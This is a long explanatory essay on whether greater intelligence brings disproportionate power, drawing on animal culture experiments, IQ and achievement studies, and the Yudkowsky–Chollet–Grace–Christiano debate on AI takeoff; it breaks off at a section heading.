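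The ages make this conclusion less certain. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children matched them on objects at a quarter of that age. Older children would probably do better, but nobody can tell how much of their improvement comes from culture, because every child grows up in one. The team also notes that the children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tests of cause and effect. Humans may have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to general intelligence than to a social skill.

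Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, used a three-stage puzzle box to test whether groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build on earlier solutions. Sliding a door released carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released apple, and turning a dial released grapes. Children got stickers instead of food. After two and a half hours, 15 of 35 children aged three and four had reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached it after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53 hours.

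The children helped each other. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which one child told another what to do, and 215 in which a child gave away a reward. The researchers saw neither behaviour in the chimpanzees or monkeys. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received lessons or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw others do.

But the team did not test children on their own. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports a follow-up in which children tested alone reached the last stage, so some of the gap between the species may come from individual problem-solving. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also questioned whether the children would have been so generous if they had been working for candy.

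### What chimpanzees and bees can learn from each other

Later experiments have narrowed the contrast between humans and other animals. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary had three months to work out how to use a kind of vending machine. They had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None succeeded. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned by watching. The skill was still hard to learn this way. One female learned it after watching nine successes, but another watched 406 and never did.

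Bumblebees can do something similar. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies failed to open the box in 12 or 24 days. Of 15 bees that foraged beside a trained bee, five learned to open it.

So humans are not the only animals that can learn what they could not invent. But in both experiments, humans invented the solution. Bridges and colleagues could train the first bees only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve on what they had learned, which cumulative culture also requires.

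There is tentative evidence of such improvement in the wild. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people released where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over several generations they travelled further and became better at finding fresh grass. By contrast, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn from demonstrations how to make or use sharp stone flakes, though that is a small sample.

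In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that animal cultures also accumulate but eventually stop developing, whereas human culture keeps going. One example of accumulation in animals is the fungus that leafcutter ants have passed from mother to daughter colonies for so long that it differs genetically from wild fungus. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that animals cannot easily imagine long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals, which even cooking breakfast requires. If Morgan is right, individual intelligence is part of the reason human culture is special.

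### How knowledge and brains could have grown together

According to the *cultural brain hypothesis*, brains grew because larger ones can hold and use more knowledge, including knowledge learned from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models this idea and a second one, in which knowledge accumulates and drives further brain growth.

Suppose an extra gram of brain lets an animal learn 1% more of what its group knows. The animal then learns ten more useful things if the group knows a thousand, but only a tenth of one if the group knows ten. Shared knowledge therefore raises the return on ability. If more able animals also add more to what the group knows, the next gram is worth even more.

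In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) simulated such a loop. It could run away in a social species that occasionally had the chance to invent useful but mentally demanding behaviour, and was more likely to when some traditions helped the individual and others helped the group. A simulation can show that the loop is possible, but not that our ancestors went through it. Shared knowledge could also reduce the need for a large brain, which is how DeSilva and colleagues explain the recent decrease in human brain size.

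If the effects of ability and knowledge multiply, we cannot divide the credit between them. Suppose a human mind achieves ten times as much as an ape's with the same knowledge, and modern knowledge makes either mind ten times as effective. A human with modern knowledge would then achieve a hundred times as much as an ape without it. Losing either the ability or the knowledge would reduce that achievement by 90%, so their shares of the credit would add up to 180%. Yudkowsky discusses a thought experiment in which engineers wire chimpanzees' brains together so that skills pass directly from one to another. Even after a million years, the chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra.

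### The one-time-gain argument

Shared knowledge may still be a reason to doubt that a machine could pull ahead of humans as humans pulled ahead of apes. Yudkowsky, who rejects this argument, sets it out at length:

1. Most of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from the ability of large numbers of people to share and accumulate knowledge.
2. Humans gained this ability by crossing a threshold, and a threshold can be crossed only once.
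3. Therefore a bigger brain or a better algorithm will not bring another lead of the same size.

A similar argument concerns the range of ideas a mind can grasp. Apes cannot represent the number thirty-seven, but if humans can already understand everything that matters, no mind can gain much by understanding more. Yudkowsky finds this argument weaker because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so humans as a whole can hardly be said to understand every idea.

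His main reply to the first version is that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People share knowledge through speech and writing, which are slow, and every new scientist spends many years learning what others already know. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against a team of volunteers on the internet. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won. If the volunteers could have copied chess skill from one brain to another, they would have been much stronger. Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, however, which weakens the example.

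The benefit of better sharing depends on how the number of new discoveries varies with existing knowledge. Suppose first that each generation makes the same number of discoveries, however much it already knows. If each generation forgets 10% of what it inherits, total knowledge levels off at about ten generations' worth of discoveries. If it forgets 1%, the total is about a hundred generations' worth, and if it forgets 0.1%, about a thousand. Each time better sharing cuts the forgetting rate tenfold, total knowledge rises tenfold, so no threshold matters more than the others.

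Now suppose that each generation adds 5% to the knowledge it receives. If 10% is lost between generations, knowledge shrinks. If 1% is lost, it grows by about 4% per generation, and if nothing is lost, by 5%. In this example, the change from shrinking to growing matters far more than any later improvement, as the one-time-gain argument requires. Yudkowsky accepts that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than the rest.

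He offers the printing press as evidence that gains continue. If speech had been the only big step, printing should not have mattered so much, yet the Industrial Revolution followed it. But the link is loose, since Britain's first factories came three centuries after Gutenberg's press, and China had printed books long before Europe without industrialising. A more general reply is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. Yudkowsky sees no reason for them to stop at humans.

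### What chimpanzees evolved to do

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans need not mean that a small increase in intelligence always brings a huge increase in power. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at teaching would have gained little, because its group knew little worth teaching. At some point in our own ancestry, these abilities began to bring large advantages, and the gap opened quickly because selection started to improve them.

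AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. *Changing selection pressures argument* explains that Christiano therefore expects no similar change of target, and no similar jump. A machine at a chimpanzee's stage of development would already do much valuable work, and its successors would improve on it step by step. These steps could still come fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano expects much faster change than under any mainstream view.

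The fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for learning fit his argument because they show that an animal's present ability can be far below what selection could easily produce. But the flies developed nothing close to a new kind of intelligence, and nobody has tried selecting apes for teaching or toolmaking.

According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the disagreement depends on whether AI developers will overlook simple, powerful changes, as evolution probably did. There were probably simple changes that made culture possible, but evolution missed them for a long time because they brought no immediate benefit. Unlike evolution, developers can work towards a benefit that is years away, but only if they think of the change. If they miss one for long enough, its discovery could still cause a jump.

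### A machine that can read everything and copy itself

A machine as clever as Alice but with no access to other people's knowledge would achieve almost nothing, or in Grace's words, "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." A machine that has read the written record starts much closer to Bob. It would still not know everything that people know, because people also learn from habits, each other and objects such as factories. The Polar Inuit, for example, could describe a kayak and still not build one. Grace nevertheless guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has learned.

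If most power comes from the shared stock of knowledge, a machine twice as clever as any human can buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone else, but it does not get technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, and Grace points out that John von Neumann's help did not make the work quick. She allows for exceptions where success depends on the most capable individual. If the best mathematicians can solve only problems of difficulty nine, a machine that solves one of difficulty ten has outdone all of them together. An AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture was an achievement of this kind.

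The cultural brain hypothesis suggests larger gains. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years reads about 3,000 books, while the largest libraries hold more than ten million. With so much more to know than one person can learn, extra capacity to learn and combine knowledge should be worth more to us than it was to an ape whose group knew very little.

Copying matters most for the one-time-gain argument, which holds that the last big threshold is behind us. That becomes doubtful if a skill learned by one machine can be given to a million others at once, because humans can't share knowledge that way. Experiments with people give some idea of what to expect. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers improved paper aeroplanes, baskets and solutions to problems. Improvements were more likely to build up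 when people could teach or talk, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. A million copies would be a large group and could teach one another perfectly. But if all of them shared every thought, they might settle on the same ideas and lose the variety that partly separate groups preserve.

Even a society of machines would need more than knowledge to gain power. Grace notes that what people can do with their society's knowledge depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and let them own things. A machine with more knowledge than any living person could still have less power than an ordinary person if its owners collected its wages and kept it from signing contracts.

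## Do the most able people achieve much more than the merely able?

Comparing people in the same society is a better way to find out what individual ability adds than comparing people with apes, because people in the same society can draw on much the same knowledge. Many people think extra ability soon stops helping. According to the *threshold hypothesis*, a higher IQ helps only up to a score of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven exceeds, so someone with an IQ of 150 would have no better prospects than someone with 120.

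Some writers argue that above a certain threshold, extra ability no longer adds to achievement, but they disagree about where the threshold is. The psychologist Russell Warne, who rejects the idea, lists several versions in a book chapter excerpted by the testing company RIOT IQ. Malcolm Gladwell and Dean Simonton put the threshold at an IQ of 120, while David Feldman put it at 150. A threshold is the most extreme kind of diminishing returns. Evidence against one is not by itself evidence for increasing returns, because returns can diminish without ever reaching zero.

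### Differences within the top 1%

The best-known evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed gifted Americans since the 1970s. Researchers found them by giving children under 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a comparison of over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability for their age. The researchers divided them into quarters by combined mathematical and verbal scores, then looked at what they had achieved more than 25 years later. Warne's chapter gives the top quarter's results relative to the bottom quarter's.

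| Achievement | Share of the general population | Odds ratio, top quarter to bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the top 5% | 5% | 2.31 |
| At least one patent | 1% | 3.01 |
| Doctorate | Under 2% | 3.56 |
| Scientific or literary publication | Under 1% for each | 4.55 to 4.97 |

An odds ratio overstates the difference when an achievement is common. For example, if 20% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, a ratio of 3.56 would mean 47% of the top quarter did, which is 2.4 times as many. That is still a large difference between two groups both far above the supposed threshold.

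Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, reached the same conclusion about adolescents in the top 1% of mathematical reasoning. Their level of ability predicted how much they achieved decades later, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicted the field.

SMPY also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on the mathematical or verbal part of the SAT. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reported that several had already produced notable scientific, literary or technical work by their early 20s. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up on the group at about age 38. By then 15% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities. In this group, 44% held doctorates, compared with about 23% of people in the top 1% and 2% of the general population.

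Whether these figures show increasing returns depends on how the gains are measured. If ability follows a bell curve, the three groups have average IQs of roughly 100, 140 and 159. Each step up adds 21 percentage points to the share with doctorates, but the second step covers about half as many IQ points, so each IQ point there seems to add about twice as much. However, the first step multiplies the share by more than 11, and the second by less than two.

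Equal steps in IQ may also represent increasingly large differences in ability. Kell and colleagues recall that Francis Galton studied the marks of the top 40 mathematics students at Cambridge in the 1860s. The examiners tried to award marks for the 44-hour final exam roughly in proportion to knowledge. The best student typically got more than twice as many marks as the second-best. If ability is distributed like these marks, achievement may rise steeply at the top of the IQ scale partly because each IQ point there represents a larger difference in ability.

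### Was it ability or schooling?

About 95% of the participants in *Who Rises to the Top?* had used some form of accelerated schooling, so their achievements don't show what the same children would have done in ordinary schools. This objection comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, as relayed in a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*.

This weakens the comparison with the general population more than the comparison within the top 1%, because the bottom quarter of that group were gifted children too. The top quarter may still have gone to better universities, but Lubinski and Benbow cite a study of the patents and publications of 1,586 SMPY participants (Park and colleagues, 2008) as evidence that the differences remain among people with similar degrees from similar universities.

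Families also had to enter their children in SMPY's talent searches, so the participants may have been unusually ambitious. Wai (2014) avoided this problem by using Project Talent, a random sample of about 400,000 American high school students first tested in 1960. He had follow-up data on 1,536 students in the top 1% of mathematical ability. According to Warne, the top quarter of these students earned doctorates at 1.52 times the rate of the bottom quarter. The gap is smaller than in SMPY, perhaps because SMPY attracted ambitious families, or because Project Talent's tests were too easy to separate the very best.

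### How tests and samples can create a plateau

Lubinski and Benbow think earlier researchers found thresholds because their studies could not have detected differences at the top. One reason is that the tests had ceilings too low to separate the most able people. If a stopwatch could not show less than 11 seconds, a national champion and an Olympic champion would look equally fast, and the Olympic champion's extra medals would look like luck. If the SMPY children had taken the SAT at 17, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum. Even when they took it before the age of 13, the 21 who later took degrees in astronomy or physics averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics, so SMPY probably understates some differences too.

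Small samples are another reason. Suppose that 5% of people with an IQ of 140 and 10% of people with an IQ of 155 eventually hold a patent. If a researcher follows 40 people from each group, there is about a one in four chance that the higher-IQ group will have no more patent holders than the other.

Self-selection can flatten the curve as well. A graduate school might admit some students for their brilliance and others for their determination. The students with the lowest test scores would tend to be the most determined, and could do as well as the rest. A researcher who studied only the admitted students might conclude that ability makes no difference, even if more ability would help each of them.

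### Samples of whole populations

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used four representative studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, rather than groups selected for talent. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. A straight line explained on average between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing the line to bend explained only about another 0.1%. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that high ability does harm.

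The average gain of 0.1% from fitting a bent line instead of a straight one cannot rule out a plateau in outcomes that depend only weakly on ability. If ability explained 10% of the differences in income, and income stopped rising at an IQ of 120, a straight line would still explain about 9.7%, because 91% of people score below 120 and the line fits them well. Allowing for the plateau would add only 0.3%.

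A sample of this size should include about 4,400 people with IQs above 120, enough to look for a threshold there. But it should include only about five people in the top 1 in 10,000, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the most exceptional people.

*Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* looked at the top of the ability range in four large data sets. Performance in education and at work kept rising with ability in all four, and the relationship was usually stronger at the top than at the bottom. This is some evidence for increasing returns, although grades and job ratings have no natural units.

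### Mathematicians and inventors

Mathematics is a good field for studying the extremes because the International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best high school students the same six hard problems. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% had spoken at the field's main congress, and 0.2% had won the Fields Medal, one of its highest honours.

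Participants could score up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule found that, after allowing for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. It was also associated with a higher chance of earning a doctorate (by 1 percentage point), speaking at the congress (by 0.1 percentage points) and winning a Fields Medal (by 0.03 percentage points). Relative to the average rates, these are increases of about 5%, 10% and 15%, so ability seems to matter most for the rarest achievements. The Fields Medal figure is shaky because only about nine participants (0.2%) won one.

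Agarwal and Gaule also found that Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as typical doctoral graduates of top-ten mathematics departments. Those graduates had already gone through years of selection for mathematical ability, so this is hard to reconcile with a threshold above which more ability makes no difference. But Olympiad results reflect practice as well as talent, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate the two.

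How much able people achieve also depends on where they live. Among participants with the same Olympiad score, those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematical publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. Poorer universities may have held them back, or they may have chosen careers that paid better.

Researchers can follow nearly all Finnish men, because most take an ability test during military service. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, cites work on patents by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. The share who became inventors rose across the whole range of scores.

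Agarwal and Gaule nevertheless call the Finnish link between IQ and invention relatively weak. Top scorers are at least seven times as likely to invent something as men with below-average scores, but 93% of top scorers never do, so the test is a poor way to pick out future inventors. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) found in data on 1.45 million Finns that having highly educated parents also made people much more likely to become inventors.

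### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

Evidence on income is more divided. Both sides cite a 2007 study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who used a long-running survey of Americans born around 1960. He found that each extra IQ point was associated with between $234 and $616 more income a year, but found no clear link between IQ and wealth once he allowed for other differences between people. A fixed number of dollars per point describes a straight line, so it can't be used to tell whether income rises faster at higher IQs, although some people cite the study as evidence that it does.

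The best evidence for a plateau comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to ability.

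These results show how able high earners are, which is different from how much able people earn. Imagine 100 exceptional workers and 2,000 merely able ones. Suppose 30% of the exceptional workers and 10% of the able ones have high incomes, and 6% and 2%, respectively, have very high incomes. Then 30 exceptional and 200 able workers have high incomes, and 6 exceptional and 40 able workers have very high incomes. Exceptional workers make up 13% of both income groups, so average ability is the same in both. Yet an exceptional worker is three times as likely as an able one to reach either income level.

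Luck can even make average ability fall at the very top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. A lucky start helps moderately skilled people a lot, but can do little for highly skilled people who would have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled people are also much more common, so the lucky ones outnumber the highly skilled at the top. One of the Swedish study's researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is born into.

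The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö repeated the analysis with about 350,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. Average ability rose more steeply near the top of the earnings range. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had test scores in the highest of nine bands, whereas in Sweden the share in that band fell among the top 3%. Average earnings also rose with ability throughout the range, and more steeply among the most able. The Finnish records replace the very highest wages with a lower standard figure, which should have made a plateau more likely to appear.

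Terviö's paper is a preliminary draft, and he could not explain why the countries differed. He suggests that some Swedish men who later became rich may not have tried hard on the test, or that the two countries may distinguish wages from investment income differently. Until someone finds the reason, the Swedish result is poor evidence of a general rule.

### Chief executives

People who run large companies are able, but not exceptionally so. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) used military records of the cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height of about a million Swedish men at age 18. The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on the three traits combined, but in the top 0.2% for pay. The traits explained less than a quarter of the difference in pay between chief executives and the general population.

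In the published version of the study, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with the traits, so there was no threshold. But the traits were far from enough to get the job. Five percent of a million men is 50,000, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden. Chief executives differed from other skilled professionals mainly in non-cognitive ability, so a test of reasoning alone would miss much of what companies look for.

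Many of the cleverest people may also not want to run a company. Science Norway reports that the researchers considered this explanation, since the pressure and uncertainty may outweigh the pay. If so, chief executives' modest scores partly reflect what able people prefer to do rather than what they could achieve.

### Why discovery may reward ability more than pay does

In the SMPY comparison, the gap between the top and bottom quarters was smallest for income and largest for publications. The same people took the same tests, so this difference must come from the outcomes. One likely reason is taste, since a gifted mathematician may choose a university post over a bank job that pays several times as much. Among the top 1 in 10,000, the median income at about age 33 was $80,000, but incomes ranged from $1,200 to $1.4 million.

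Pay also depends on a person's position. A company has one chief executive, and whoever gets the job receives its salary, even if ten other candidates would have done the work equally well. In research, a small lead in ability can decide who solves a problem first, or whether anyone solves it at all.

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed another reason in 1957. He wanted to explain why a few researchers in a laboratory publish far more than their colleagues. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Shockley suggested that a researcher's output is proportional to the product of their abilities at these eight steps. Someone 50% better than a colleague at every step would then produce about 25 times as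 much (1.5<sup>8</sup>).

The model has strongly increasing returns. Suppose that an average researcher has an ability of 1 at every step and produces one paper a year. Raising each ability from 1 to 1.1 would add 1.1 papers a year, while raising each from 1.4 to 1.5 would add almost 11. Greater reliability similarly has increasing returns in a job that fails if any step fails, until every step is fully reliable.

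The 25-fold difference depends on a researcher being 50% better at all eight of Shockley's steps. Several of those steps call for persistence or judgment that an IQ test may not measure. If higher intelligence makes a researcher 50% better at only three steps, output rises 3.4-fold instead of 25-fold. Differences in the other five steps could then make output vary widely among equally intelligent people.

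Kell and colleagues found large differences in output among their 320 participants. Twenty-one had produced music, and one of them made 500 of the 872 productions. Three people made 300 of the group's 687 software contributions. All 320 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on at least one test, so ability as the SAT measures it probably explains little of the gap. Where a few people produce most of the work in a field, it may therefore be drive or luck, rather than intelligence, that has steep returns.

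Shockley's multiplication also doesn't apply to every kind of work. If the steps take time but rarely fail, a person who does all eight 50% faster finishes only 50% more projects. Ability should therefore bring much steeper returns in work where one mistake ruins the project, such as a long mathematical proof, than in routine work where mistakes are easy to correct.

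## Why have people with very high IQs not taken over?

The most able people make far more than their share of discoveries, but they do not run the world. Some critics of the intelligence explosion conclude that a machine cleverer than people would not run it either.

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. In his view they do neither, so "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". He thinks people are limited by their surroundings, above all by the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. He also thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body, would probably achieve no more than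 a clever person does today. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

Grace adds that Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, is not a major force in the world, and that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average. She also notices that people who become hugely successful through cleverness are often writers, actors or comedians, who display it to an audience. If intelligence were so useful for making decisions, she would expect people who use it that way to be at least as successful.

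Ted Chiang and Bryan Caplan ask instead why clever people have not made anyone cleverer. Chiang, a science fiction writer, published *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* in The New Yorker in 2021. He wrote that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, yet none of them has raised anyone's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a superhuman mind. He added that "none of them can even increase the intelligence of animals." Erik Hoel quotes the passage in The Intrinsic Perspective and agrees with Chiang's conclusion, but not with this argument for it. Caplan, an economist, wrote on Econlib (2013) that even clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence do not seem to get any smarter.

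Their argument is about the return on reinvestment, and its examples are weaker than they look. Mery and Kawecki did make animals more intelligent, by breeding fruit flies that learned faster. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) notes that people's raw scores on some tests have risen by the equivalent of 30 points in about a century, which he attributes to better food and more schooling. It is disputed whether people became more intelligent or only better at abstract puzzles, and the gains did not come from very intelligent people redesigning brains. But a reader of Caplan's post pointed out that clever people have no good way to modify their brains, whereas a machine might be able to edit its own program.

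### How clever should leaders be?

Chollet and Grace argue about the return on ability. To judge their evidence, we need to know how clever we should expect leaders to be if intelligence helps people succeed.

Suppose success correlates with IQ at 0.4. Hsu gives about this figure for test scores and university performance, and it is near the top of the range that Brown, Wai and Chabris found for education, work, health and social life. Suppose also that returns are linear, so that every 15 points of IQ add 0.4 standard deviations to a person's average success. If IQ and success both follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

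| IQ | Average success, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of being among the most successful 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 130 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 160 | 1.6 | 1 in 100 |

A person with an IQ of 160 is about 400 times as likely to reach the top group as a person with an IQ of 100, but 99% of people with an IQ of 160 do not reach it. The average success at that IQ is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in eighteen exceeds that level.

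In a country of 60 million people, the 6,000 most successful are on average almost four standard deviations above the mean in success. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.4 puts their average IQ about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, at 124. About 1,900 people in the country have an IQ of at least 160, and roughly 25 of them would be among the 6,000. The other places go to people who are moderately clever and have large advantages in other ways, such as drive, family or luck, because there are so many more of them.

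If returns to intelligence are linear, we should therefore expect leaders to be moderately clever. The same calculation gives an average IQ of 116 for the top 1% by success, close to the level at which Swedish top earners' scores stopped rising. The top 1 in 10,000 would average 159 only if the correlation between IQ and success were 1. That would mean nothing except IQ affected success, which few people believe, even among those who expect much from intelligence.

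The calculation doesn't show that returns are linear, because a standard deviation of success can be worth different amounts of money at different levels. Suppose that each one doubles a person's income. If the typical income at an IQ of 100 is 100, it would then be 132 at 115, 174 at 130, 230 at 145 and 303 at 160. Each step adds more money than the one before, so returns in money increase, but the richest people and their IQs are the same as before. As with the Swedish top earners, the average score of presidents or billionaires therefore can't show whether returns increase.

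Mensa is a poor test for the simpler reason that its members joined for company and have no common agenda. There are also only roughly 150,000 of them, while about 160 million people in the world are in the top 2% by IQ. If clever people had power, we would expect to find it in governments, companies and laboratories rather than in Mensa.

Scientists seem to be much cleverer than politicians. For a 1952 book, the psychologist Anne Roe gave an unusually hard test to 64 eminent American scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Julian Schwinger. Hsu reports that their median scores on both the mathematical and verbal parts were around four standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 160. Universities select for test-taking ability long before anyone becomes eminent, so part of this result reflects who was allowed to enter science. Even so, ability probably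 matters more in physics than in politics.

### Why scores above 160 mean little

Nobody can study how people with an IQ of 190 fare, because tests cannot reliably identify them. Only about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. The publisher of the WAIS-IV, a widely used test for adults, set its scale by testing 2,200 Americans. That sample had about a 7% chance of including even one such person. The publisher would have needed to test more than 300,000 people to expect ten. Scores near the top of the scale therefore rest on the assumption that the bell curve keeps the same shape there.

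Chance also affects high scores more than average ones. Hsu puts the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions at 0.90 to 0.95. People who score 160 once would therefore average between 154 and 157 the next time, because some of them were lucky the first time. To separate 160 from 170, a test would need many questions that almost nobody can answer, and a tester would need thousands of exceptional people to check which questions work. The IQs of 200 that newspapers attribute to child prodigies usually come from the old method of dividing mental age by real age, so they are not on the same scale.

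The human evidence therefore ends at about four standard deviations above the mean. Any claim about the effects of intelligence beyond that point is an extrapolation, whether it predicts large gains or small ones.

### From clever people to other minds

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that human minds are too alike to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. It also can't have contained a complicated new mechanism that ordinary brains lack. If such a mechanism required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. The mechanism would hardly ever work, so selection would do little to spread those genes. Complicated mechanisms therefore tend to be universal in a species. MIRI's reply compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and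 slightly different ornaments.

Yudkowsky then applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, so by the same logic no human could walk on the Moon. He also argues that no human, not even von Neumann, could have worked out the strategy of the board game Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did so after three days of playing against itself.

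These examples refute the rule that the best member of a species marks the limit for all minds. Chollet could answer that humans reached the Moon because of culture rather than individual brains, and shared knowledge certainly accounts for much of the difference. But that is an argument about culture, and the modest careers of people with high IQs would not strengthen it.

We can't learn from observing von Neumann what a brain 100 times the size of his could do. It might transform the economy or do little more than he did, and he would have looked the same in either case. The fact that people with very high IQs have not taken over is stronger evidence against the claim that a machine only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person would take control through its intelligence alone. Many people have been slightly more intelligent than everyone around them, and that was rarely enough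 to give them control.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. If so, AI systems should pass through the human range almost at once, and a machine would be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, called this argument superficially plausible.

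Grace thinks the human range is wide, and her main evidence is chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which means odds of 100,000 to one that the best would beat the worst. She estimates a gap of 400 to 2,800 points between amateur play and random moves. The range among human players could therefore be anywhere from somewhat narrower than the range below it to five times as wide.

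AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects similar cases. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Hsu wrote in Nautilus that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a scale on which each step down meant ten times as much impact. Landau gave Einstein 0.5 and himself 2.5, which he later improved to 2, so he credited Einstein with at least 30 times his own impact.

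All of these measures mix ability with practice. A chess champion has usually studied the game since childhood, and an average person who did the same would be far better than a beginner. Landau was also rating contributions, which depend on choosing the right problem at the right time. The evidence shows that human performance varies enormously, but not how much of the variation comes from differences in the brain.

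AI Impacts explains how nearly identical brains could still perform very differently. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. Suppose each person is born with one new mutation that harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of offspring by 1%. Mutations will accumulate until selection removes them as fast as they arise, at an average of 100 per person. Some people will have 80 and others 120, and they will differ in ability although their brains have the same design.

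If this is the main source of human differences, the distance between an average person and a genius shows how much damage a faulty part does. We can infer little from it about what an improved design would add, or how hard one would be to find. AI Impacts points out that a brain-dead person's brain has almost the same structure as a healthy one. That similarity doesn't mean that a machine at the level of a brain-dead person is close to human intelligence.

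### Alexander's four explanations

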